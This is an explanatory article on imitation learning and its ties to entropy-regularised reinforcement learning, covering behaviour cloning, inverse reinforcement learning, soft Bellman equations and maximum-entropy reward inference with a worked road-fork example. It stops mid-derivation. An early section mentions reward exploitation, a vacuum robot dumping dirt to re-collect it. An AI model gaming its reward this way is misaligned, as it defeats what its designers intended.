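# Imitation learning and its relation to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

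## What is imitation learning, and what must a reader know first?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone or something performing it. The recordings might show a person steering a car, an engineer guiding a robot arm by remote control, or a tutor's written answers to questions. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Papers usually call the source of the recordings the "expert", but "demonstrator" is a safer word because the behaviour need not be expert, or even good.

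Imitation learning has two main approaches. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's actions directly. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, under which those actions make sense, and then trains a policy to score well on it. Both have close mathematical ties to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning whose objective also rewards randomness in the learner's choices.

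### Why demonstrate at all?

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a policy by trial and error, needs a reward function, and somebody has to write it. This is easy for chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which have no obvious formula. Writing a reward function can be hard even for tasks that look trivial, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a robot that must insert a peg using only camera pixels. Driving is harder still because a good driver balances several aims at once. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it as their example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down.

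A reward that looks sensible can also encourage unwanted behaviour. If a vacuum robot earns a point for every piece of dirt it picks up, its best policy is to tip the dirt out and pick it up again. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give this kind of reward exploitation as one reason to demonstrate a task instead of scoring it. They add that a robot learning by trial and error has to try bad actions, sometimes where these are expensive or dangerous.

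Demonstrations can help even where a clear reward exists, because they spare the learner much of the search. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, started from a network trained on human play. However, reinforcement learning may work better where a good simulator makes trial and error easy, as Gammelli and colleagues note, and a poor or inconsistent demonstrator may leave the learner short of the performance its designers wanted.

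### States, actions and a fork in the road

The standard model of a task with many steps is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, and the learner takes an action. The dynamics give the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in state s. The horizon T is the number of steps, which may be infinite.

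Each step also yields a reward r(s, a). The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later ones shrunk by a discount γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of three steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Language models fit the same framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the dynamics append that token to the text.

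A much smaller example is enough to explain most of the ideas that follow. A driver makes the same trip 100 times, taking the north road at a fork on 73 trips and the south road on 27. The problem has one state (the fork), two actions and a horizon of one step. For convenience, we treat 0.73 and 0.27 as the driver's true probabilities, although 100 real trips would only be enough to estimate them to within about nine percentage points either way.

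One more quantity describes what a policy does once it is running. The state-action distribution, which many papers call the occupancy measure, records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

Strictly, the entries of the occupancy measure add up to one only after rescaling. For the single fork, they are 0.73 for north and 0.27 for south. Suppose the north road leads to a second junction. The driver reaches it on 73 trips in 100, so with γ = 0.9 the actions there have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.657. A learner that tossed a coin at the fork would give them a total weight of only 0.45, even if it copied the driver perfectly at the second junction, because a policy's early actions affect which states it reaches later.

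The state-action distribution also determines the expected return, which is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Two policies with the same distribution therefore have the same expected return under any reward function of state and action. This means an imitator that matches the demonstrator's distribution also matches its expected return, even if the reward is unknown.

### Entropy, log loss and KL divergence

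Entropy measures how spread out a set of choices is. It is the average of minus the log probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The driver's entropy is 0.73 × 0.315 + 0.27 × 1.309 = 0.583 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two options. A driver who always went north would have an entropy of zero.

For each recorded action, a policy's log loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. A policy that gives north a probability of 0.73 has a log loss of 0.315 on every northbound trip and 1.309 on every southbound one, for an average of 0.583. That average equals the driver's own entropy, and no policy can get below it. A policy that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 on every trip.

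The gap between those two averages, 0.110, is a KL divergence. This measures how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. The forward direction puts the demonstrator first and averages over the demonstrator's behaviour. With the driver as demonstrator and the coin as learner, it is 0.73 ln(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 ln(0.27/0.5) = 0.110. The reverse direction averages over the learner's behaviour and gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.73) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.27) = 0.119.

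Those two figures are close, but they need not be. The table compares four policies a learner might adopt at the fork.

| Learner's policy (north/south) | Entropy | Average log loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73/27 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.110 | 0.119 |
| 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.699 | 0.115 | 0.089 |
| 100/0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.315 |

By forward KL, the coin imitates the driver slightly better than the 90/10 policy does, but by reverse KL the 90/10 policy is better. The last row shows why the two rankings differ. The learner in that row never goes south, which the driver does on 27 trips, so its forward KL is infinite. Its reverse KL is finite because reverse KL averages only over the learner's own actions, and the driver often goes north too.

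In every row, the average log loss equals the driver's entropy plus the forward KL. Training cannot change the driver's entropy, so lowering the log loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, the kind of machine learning that fits a function to labelled examples. The recorded states are the inputs, the demonstrator's actions are the labels, and training adjusts the policy to predict the actions from the states. It needs no reward, simulator or knowledge of the dynamics. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, do not assume that the demonstrator performs well. They define the aim as coming close to the demonstrator's expected return on a reward the learner never sees. At the fork, cloning with log loss produces the 73/27 policy, which has the lowest achievable loss.

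Histories of imitation learning usually start with Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a 30-by-32 camera image, a coarse laser range image and one signal for the brightness of the road. It had 29 hidden units and 45 outputs, each representing a different turn curvature. After half an hour of training, it drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Its performance in these limited test conditions was comparable to that of the university's best vision-based system, which had taken many months of hand tuning.

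Pomerleau trained the 1988 version of ALVINN on 1,200 computer-generated road images. The "correct" action for each image was the curvature that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead, so the demonstrator was a formula, although accounts of ALVINN often describe it as learning from a human driver. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a follow-up paper, describes a version that learned in under five minutes from watching a person drive. Osa and colleagues list earlier examples of this kind of work from 1964 and 1969, and credit the name "behavioral cloning" to Bain and Sammut in 1996.

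Pomerleau had already noted two weaknesses of imitation learning in 1988. He warned that a network trained on a human's driving would also need examples of recovering from mistakes, because careful drivers seldom stray from the middle of the road, so their driving doesn't show the network what to do once it drifts off the demonstrated path. He also reported that at forks the network could favour two quite different directions at once, one for each road, and the steering then often swung back and forth between them.

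Cloning is still the usual first stage of training. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes how language models first learn to predict the next token of web text under log loss, which is cloning with the people who wrote the text as demonstrators. The models are then trained on selected conversations and code, some of it written by people hired for the purpose, and after that by reinforcement learning, which Vedder says now takes most of the computing. Robotics is at an earlier point in the same sequence. Laboratories are trying to scale up imitation despite a shortage of data, and reinforcement learning for robots remains largely unsolved. As an example of what imitation can already do, Vedder cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose early training included first-person recordings of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots. It could then control robots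 on basic tasks without task-specific training.

Vedder is a roboticist arguing for a research programme, and he calls his own history of language models "slightly wrong". But Foster and colleagues take a similar view of cloning's role, calling it the dominant method for learning from a fixed set of recordings.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds a policy. A second step then trains a policy on the inferred reward. To show how this differs from cloning, Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing some example routes. Cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the demonstrator never visited. An inferred reward might capture a preference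 for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which the robot can apply anywhere on the map.

Osa and colleagues credit the name "inverse reinforcement learning" to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page conference abstract. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave three algorithms. Two assume that the demonstrator's whole policy is available, and the third works from a finite set of recordings. Ng and Russell also found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, a difficulty the field still faces. According to Rawat and Rust, their motives were partly scientific, since rewards can model how animals and people learn, and partly practical, since a reward is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy.

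Control engineers were studying this question as "inverse optimal control" in the 1960s, before it got its current name. Rawat and Rust show that economists independently developed closely related mathematics to infer people's preferences from their choices over time. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

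Osa and colleagues argue that the choice of approach for a task depends on whether the policy or the reward describes the behaviour more compactly. The resources required also matter, because inverse reinforcement learning usually has to find a good policy again for each reward it considers, which requires either knowing the dynamics or having an environment to practise in.

It also needs a theory of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Suppose the north road at the fork is quicker and the proposed reward is minus the travel time. A driver who maximised that reward would go north on all 100 trips. If the two roads took equally long, any split would be optimal, and 73/27 would be no more likely than 27/73. Strict maximisation therefore cannot explain a driver who favours one road but doesn't always take it. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning can, because its optimal policy chooses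 better actions more often but not every time.

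## What does an entropy term do to a reinforcement learner?

An entropy term rewards a learner for spreading out its choices. Without one, a learner gains nothing by randomising if the rewards are known. For example, if the north road at a fork has a reward of 1 and the south road has a reward of 0, a learner without the term always goes north.

Longer tasks work the same way if the learner can see the full state. Moving all the probability in a state to the action with the highest expected return never lowers the return, so at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Eysenbach and Levine cite this standard result in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) before adding entropy to the objective.

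### The exponential policy

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which many papers call maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every step. The weight α on the entropy is the temperature:

objective = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(π(· | sₜ))]

For a single choice, the learner maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − α Σ π(a) ln π(a)

To find the best policy, define a distribution p* that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/temperature):

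p*(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(a)/α)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(a) = α ln p*(a) + α ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

α ln Z − α · D(π‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals p*. So p* is the soft-optimal policy, and the highest total any policy can reach is α ln Z, known as the soft value.

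At the fork, the rewards of 1 and 0 give these results:

| Temperature | North | South | Entropy | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.692 | 7.44 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.582 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.365 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

At temperature 1, the soft-optimal policy matches the driver's 73/27 split. It scores 0.73 in reward plus 0.58 in entropy, or 1.31 in total. Always going north would score 1 with no entropy, and choosing by coin toss would score 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. At temperature 0.1, the learner goes south about once in 22,000 trips.

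The policy depends only on the difference between the rewards divided by the temperature. Adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing, and doubling both has the same effect as halving the temperature. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that a separate temperature therefore adds no generality but makes the link to ordinary reinforcement learning easier to see. As the temperature approaches zero, the soft-optimal policy approaches the reward-maximising one.

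### Many steps: the soft Bellman equations

In a longer task, an action also affects which choices come later. Reinforcement learning handles this with the Bellman equations, which define the value of each state in terms of the states that can follow it. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing. With entropy in the objective, the equations become "soft":

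Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

The first line, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state, s′. The second line replaces the ordinary rule that V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). Choosing an action in each state is the single-choice problem again, with Q in place of r. The best total for that problem was α ln Z, so V is a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The third line is the exponential policy again, with V making the probabilities add up to one.

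The log-sum-exp acts as a softened maximum. With n actions, it lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus α ln n. For the fork at temperature 1, it is between 1 and 1.69.

A state's soft value exceeds its maximum Q-value because the learner has more than one action to choose from. Suppose the north road leads to a junction with two onward roads, each with a reward of 0. An ordinary learner gives the junction a value of 0, but the junction's soft value at temperature 1 is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With γ = 0.9, Q for going north rises from 1 to 1.62, and the probability of going north rises from 0.73 to 0.84.

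The policy therefore depends on how a designer lists the actions. Listing the north road twice, as two lanes, would raise its total probability from 0.73 to 0.84 without changing anything about the trip.

### Entropy as a penalty for leaving a reference policy

Entropy can also be written as a distance from uniform choice. For n actions,

H(π) = ln n − D(π‖uniform)

For the driver, this gives 0.693 − 0.110 = 0.583, as in the earlier table of policies. If every state has the same number of actions and the task has a fixed length, the ln n terms add up to the same total for every policy. Maximising reward plus weighted entropy is then the same as maximising reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a uniform policy.

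Nothing requires the reference policy to be uniform. The general objective is

expected value of Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − α · D(π(· | sₜ)‖π_ref(· | sₜ))]

and the same derivation gives

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α)

V(s) = α ln Σₐ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The learner starts from the reference probabilities and shifts them towards better actions. If the reference gives north a probability of only 10 per cent, the fork's rewards at temperature 1 raise it to 23 per cent. An action with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however good it is. A reference that splits its northbound probability between the two lanes removes the double-counting problem and restores the 73/27 split. In language-model training, the reference is often a cloned policy.

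*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses this KL form and calls the exponential solution the Boltzmann policy, a name from physics. Its counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning is the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same penalty in a model of the brain, with a default policy as the reference.

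*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives an example with the same numbers as the fork. A controller can bias a fair coin. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails a cost of 0, and the KL divergence between the biased coin and the fair one is added to the expected cost. The total is lowest, at 0.38, when the probability of heads is 0.27. The controller could rule out heads altogether, but the total would then be 0.69, all of it from the KL divergence.

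Todorov introduced this class of problems in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. A change of variable, z = exp(−cost still to come), makes the Bellman equation linear, so a computer can solve it without searching over actions. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method found shortest path lengths about five times faster than standard dynamic programming. He also found that a state in this framework is worth more when there are several ways to finish the task from it, as at the junction, and he described this as a preference for error tolerance.

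### Control as probabilistic inference

The exponential policy can also be read as the probability that a driver took each action, given that the trip went well. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to each step for whether the step was "optimal", and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward). Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, so we subtract 1 from both rewards at the fork. The probability of "yes" is then exp(0) = 1 for north and exp(−1) = 0.37 for south. If both roads were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives north a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 0.73.

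Over many steps, the same calculation runs backwards from the end of the task. The log probability that all remaining steps are optimal takes the place of Q and V. Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* similarly links control to inferring a hidden state from noisy measurements. The two problems obey the same equation, so algorithms for one can solve the other, but this holds only for control problems with a suitable cost, such as the KL cost above.

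However, the inference reading goes wrong when outcomes are partly a matter of luck. Conditioning on success makes lucky outcomes look more likely than they are, and the first soft Bellman equation becomes (with α and γ equal to 1)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp(V(s′))]

Suppose an action with no immediate reward leads with equal probability to a state worth 3 or a state worth −9. The average is −3, but this formula gives 2.31, so the learner would take a bad gamble. Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics at their true probabilities and letting only the policy change, which restores the ordinary average. The match with inference is then exact for deterministic dynamics and approximate otherwise.

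Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories, including the random outcomes, biases a learner towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. They instead use causal entropy, which sums the entropy of each action given only the information available when the learner acts. The objective in this section already uses causal entropy.

### Why add entropy when there is nobody to imitate?

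Most people who use entropy-regularised reinforcement learning have no demonstrator in mind, and one reason they use it is to encourage exploration. A learner usually has to discover the rewards, and if it commits to the first strategy that works, it may never find a better one. In *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) removed the entropy term at different points while training a simulated walking robot. When they removed it at the start, the policy collapsed into nearly deterministic behaviour. Removing it halfway through had little effect because the learner had already explored enough. An entropy term can also prolong exploration unnecessarily, which is how Gao and colleagues explain their method's poor results on a simpler hopping task.

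Entropy is a crude way to encourage exploration, because the exponential policy depends on the estimated value of each road and ignores how often the learner has tried it. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), which criticises Levine's framing, starts instead from Thompson sampling. In that method, the learner draws one plausible version of the task from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, so it experiments most where it is uncertain.

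The other reason is robustness to changes in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine proved that any policy's expected reward plus entropy equals its expected reward under the worst of a certain set of altered reward functions. At temperature 1, the worst one is r(s, a) − ln π(a | s), which adds least to the reward for the actions the policy takes most often. For the 73/27 policy at the fork, both roads score 1.31 under this altered reward. A 99/1 policy would average only 1.05 under its own worst case.

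Their result for altered dynamics is weaker. It gives a lower bound on worst-case performance, and the learner has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward, which can be hard to compute without knowing the dynamics.

Eysenbach and Levine also trained a simulated robot to insert a peg, then moved the hole to the most harmful position they could find within a set distance. For small shifts, learners trained with and without an entropy term both succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the learner with the entropy term still solved the task, and beyond that neither did. The learner with the entropy term had learned many routes to the hole, while the other always used the same one. In a separate test that knocked a puck off course, only the highest temperature protected against larger disturbances.

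An entropy term has a different effect from adding noise to a deterministic policy. In a navigation task, the entropy-regularised learner moved precisely near penalised areas and varied its movements in open space, while a deterministic policy with added noise strayed into the penalised areas. The exponential policy makes this adjustment automatically because its actions become less random as the differences in Q grow.

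### From soft actor-critic to diffusion policies

Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), made entropy a standard part of robot learning. It was designed for continuous actions such as joint movements. One neural network, the critic, estimates the soft Q. Another, the actor, learns a policy close to the exponential one. The method can reuse old experience, which saves data. Haarnoja and colleagues reported the best results at the time on a range of simulated control tasks, with very similar performance across training runs. A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), added a way to tune the temperature automatically to keep entropy near a chosen level.

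With continuous actions, the sum in Z becomes an integral that is usually impossible to compute exactly. Soft actor-critic instead uses a Gaussian policy, whose entropy has a simple formula, and minimises its reverse KL divergence from the exponential policy. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the exponential policy has two peaks, but the Gaussian has only one and will tend to settle on one side.

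Much recent work therefore replaces the Gaussian with a diffusion or flow policy. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, usually adding fresh noise at each one. A flow policy moves the initial noise along a learned velocity field with no further randomness. Both can represent many peaks, and both already work well in imitation learning, where demonstrations supply examples of the actions to produce. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) point out in *Reverse Flow Matching* that reinforcement learning has no such examples, because nobody can sample directly from its target, the exponential policy.

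The other difficulty is computing the entropy, which requires the probability density of the chosen action. A diffusion policy can reach the same action by infinitely many noise paths. Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* that calculating the density requires summing over all of these paths, which is intractable.

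Researchers have found several ways around this. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each refinement step as a separate decision with a density that is easy to compute. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) maximises the entropy of a Gaussian, which is a lower bound on the true entropy. Thilges and colleagues train the policy to follow the slope of the soft Q, without computing the action's density or tracing errors back through every refinement step. Across 63 simulated environments, their method matched or beat strong competitors and took about as long to train as efficient Gaussian methods.

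Flow policies are more tractable because each starting point leads to exactly one action. The entropy of the actions equals the entropy of the initial noise plus the average amount by which the flow spreads it out. For example, a one-dimensional flow that doubles every distance adds ln 2. *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating the spread in a single step is fast but inaccurate when the flow bends. The paper's policy produces each action in one step, but its training uses several steps to estimate entropy.

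The flow policy from Gao and colleagues outperforms soft actor-critic on some tasks but not others. On a simulated kitchen benchmark with seven tasks, it completed 40 per cent, against 12 per cent for soft actor-critic. Much of that lead came from generating eight candidate actions and choosing the one with the highest estimated value. Without this step, the flow policy completed only 14 per cent. On four standard movement tasks, the flow policy scored higher on two and soft actor-critic scored higher on the other two, one of them narrowly.

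## How does inverse reinforcement learning use entropy to find a reward?

The first formulation of inverse reinforcement learning had no entropy in it, and a trivial answer satisfied it.

### The zero-reward problem

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* looked for rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal in the ordinary sense. Fischer (2012) restates the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. If we number the actions so that the demonstrator always takes action 1, then every other action a must satisfy

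(P₁ − Pₐ) V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R

Here R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities under the two actions, and V is the value of each state if the demonstrator keeps acting the same way. In words, the demonstrator's action must lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

If every reward is zero, every value is zero too, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 and holds whatever the demonstrator did. Any constant reward also satisfies it. Such a reward is consistent with the behaviour, but a policy trained on it could do anything.

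Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. This helps when the demonstrator really is optimal for some informative reward. The driver who goes north on 73 trips in 100 is not optimal for any such reward, because both roads are optimal only if their rewards are equal, which is the constant reward again. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in a later margin-based method. When the demonstrations are imperfect, there is often no reward that makes them both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

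### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the more modest goal of finding a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward, without necessarily recovering that reward.

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature is a number that describes a state or action, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. With features φ and unknown weights θ, the reward is r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), meaning each feature times its weight, added up. A policy's feature counts are the expected discounted totals of the features:

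μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]

Since the reward is linear, the weights come outside the expectation, and the expected return is θ · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature counts therefore have equal expected returns, whatever the weights are.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver whose trips in one month include 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges. If each interstate mile has a reward of −1 and each bridge −2, the month's total is −160.3. A policy with the same two counts would have the same total as the driver, whatever the values of these two rewards.

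Matching the counts approximately is almost as good as matching them exactly. If the two sets of counts are within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the reward weights add up to at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward isn't quite linear in the features, the extra shortfall is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation. Matching features is easier than matching the whole state-action distribution because there are usually far fewer features than states, but the guarantee covers only rewards built from the chosen features.

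Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. The final policy is a mixture that picks one of the trained policies at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. For the driver at the fork, the mixture would be "always north" on 73 per cent of trips and "always south" on the rest. The number of demonstrations sufficient for their guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. In the fork's mixture, each policy is optimal for a different reward, so no single reward explains the driver's choices.

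Feature matching also doesn't determine a single policy. In the interstate example, a policy could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drive in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and cross 12 bridges. Its feature counts would about match the driver's, but its routes would look nothing like the driver's.

### Entropy as the tie-breaker

Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among the distributions that fit the data. They selected the one with the highest entropy, because any other choice would express a preference that the data don't support.

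Suppose a driver chooses between routes of 1, 2 and 3 miles and averages 1.7 miles per trip, and distance is the only feature. Many policies have that average. The table compares three of them, each written as the percentages of trips on the 1-, 2- and 3-mile routes.

| Policy | Average miles | Entropy | Worst-case log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/70/0 | 1.7 | 0.61 | infinite |
| 65/0/35 | 1.7 | 0.65 | infinite |
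| 49.5/31/19.5 | 1.7 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The last policy has the highest entropy of any policy with the right average. Each extra mile multiplies the probability by about 0.63, so this is the exponential policy for a reward of about −0.47 per mile at temperature 1. The reward is the natural log of the unrounded factor.

The last column shows why high entropy is also a safe choice. In a prediction game, we choose a policy to predict the driver's routes, and an opponent chooses any behaviour for the driver that averages 1.7 miles. We want a low log loss. If we predict with either of the first two policies, the opponent sends the driver down the route we ruled out, and the loss is infinite. Under the maximum-entropy policy, the log loss is 0.70 on the shortest route and rises by 0.47 with each extra mile. Its average is always 1.03, because it depends only on the average distance, which the opponent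 cannot change. No other prediction can guarantee a lower average, because the opponent could make the driver follow the maximum-entropy policy. The average log loss cannot be lower than the driver's entropy, which would then be 1.03.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proved the same result for tasks with many steps, where the learner knows the dynamics but sees each state only when it arrives. The guarantee is about predicting behaviour on average, and its strength depends on the features. If drivers care about scenery but no feature records it, the worst case has to allow for any preference about scenery.

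### From feature counts to reward weights

The maximum-entropy method never asks for a reward directly. It poses a problem about policies:

maximise H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)]

subject to μ(π) = μ_D

H is the causal entropy, and μ_D stands for the demonstrator's feature counts, averaged over the recordings. The probabilities in each state must also add up to one.

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a penalty. Give each feature a multiplier θ and define the Lagrangian:

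Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_D)

If a policy misses the target on any feature, some choice of θ makes Λ as low as we like. If it hits every target, the second term is zero and Λ is the entropy. So we can solve the original problem by finding the lowest Λ that any θ gives for each policy, then choosing the policy for which this value is highest. It is easier to reverse the order, finding the best policy for a fixed θ and then adjusting θ.

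With θ fixed, θ · μ_D is a constant that no policy can affect. The rest of the Lagrangian is

E[Σₜ γᵗ (θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ln π(aₜ | sₜ))]

This is the objective of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning at temperature 1, with θ · φ as the reward. The multipliers act as reward weights, although the original problem had no reward. Gleave and Toyer set the derivative with respect to each action probability to zero and get the soft Bellman equations. The best policy for a given θ is therefore the soft-optimal policy π_θ.

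The highest value of Λ for a given θ is

g(θ) = V_θ(start) − θ · μ_D

where V_θ(start) is the soft value of the starting state, averaged if there are several. It remains to find the θ that minimises g. The gradient is a difference of feature counts:

∇g(θ) = μ(π_θ) − μ_D

Changing the weights θ also changes the policy, but this has no first-order effect on g because the policy is already the best one for θ. The gradient of g is therefore the difference between the learner's feature counts and the demonstrator's. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the two sets of counts are equal, as the constraint requires.

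The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Start with a guess for θ.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task to find the soft-optimal policy.
3. Work forwards from the start to find how often that policy visits each state and action, and add up its feature counts.
4. Raise the weight of any feature the demonstrator has more of, lower the weight of any feature the learner has more of, and return to step 2.

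At the fork, the single feature is 1 for north and 0 for south, so the driver's count is 0.73. With θ = 0, the learner chooses north with probability 0.50, so its count is 0.50. With a step size of 4, the first step raises θ by 4 × 0.23, to 0.92, which gives north a probability of 0.715. The next two steps raise θ to 0.98 and 0.99. θ settles at 0.995, where the learner goes north on 73 per cent of trips.

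Solving for the policy and the weights in the opposite order is valid only if it gives the same answer as the original problem. Gleave and Toyer note that the problem is not convex in general in the action probabilities at each step, because a later feature count depends on products of them. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by using a different variable, the probability of a whole sequence of actions, each conditioned on what has happened so far. The entropy is then concave and the constraints are linear. Their proof also requires that some policy can achieve the target counts and that every action has a positive probability. A driver who always went north would violate the last condition, since θ would grow forever without the count ever reaching 1. A common fix, which *Navigate Like a Cabbie* uses, is to penalise large weights and accept a slight mismatch in the counts.

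Writing the problem in terms of the state-action distribution also makes it convex. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, do this for large populations in which each member responds to the behaviour of the crowd. They use long-run average reward instead of discounting, so the usual proof that the soft Bellman equations have a single solution no longer applies, and they provide a new one. In two simulated examples, of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators'. However, the theory treats the demonstrators' feature counts as known, so it does not show how many demonstrations the method needs.

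### The same answer from maximum likelihood

Choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable, assuming the demonstrator is soft-optimal, gives the same answer as solving the constrained problem.

For a soft-optimal policy, the log probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state gives

ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

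Now add this up along a demonstration, discounting each step. The value of each new state appears once with a plus sign and once, at the following step, with a minus sign. These terms cancel on average, leaving the discounted rewards minus the soft value of the start. Averaged over the demonstrations, the log likelihood is

θ · μ_D − V_θ(start)

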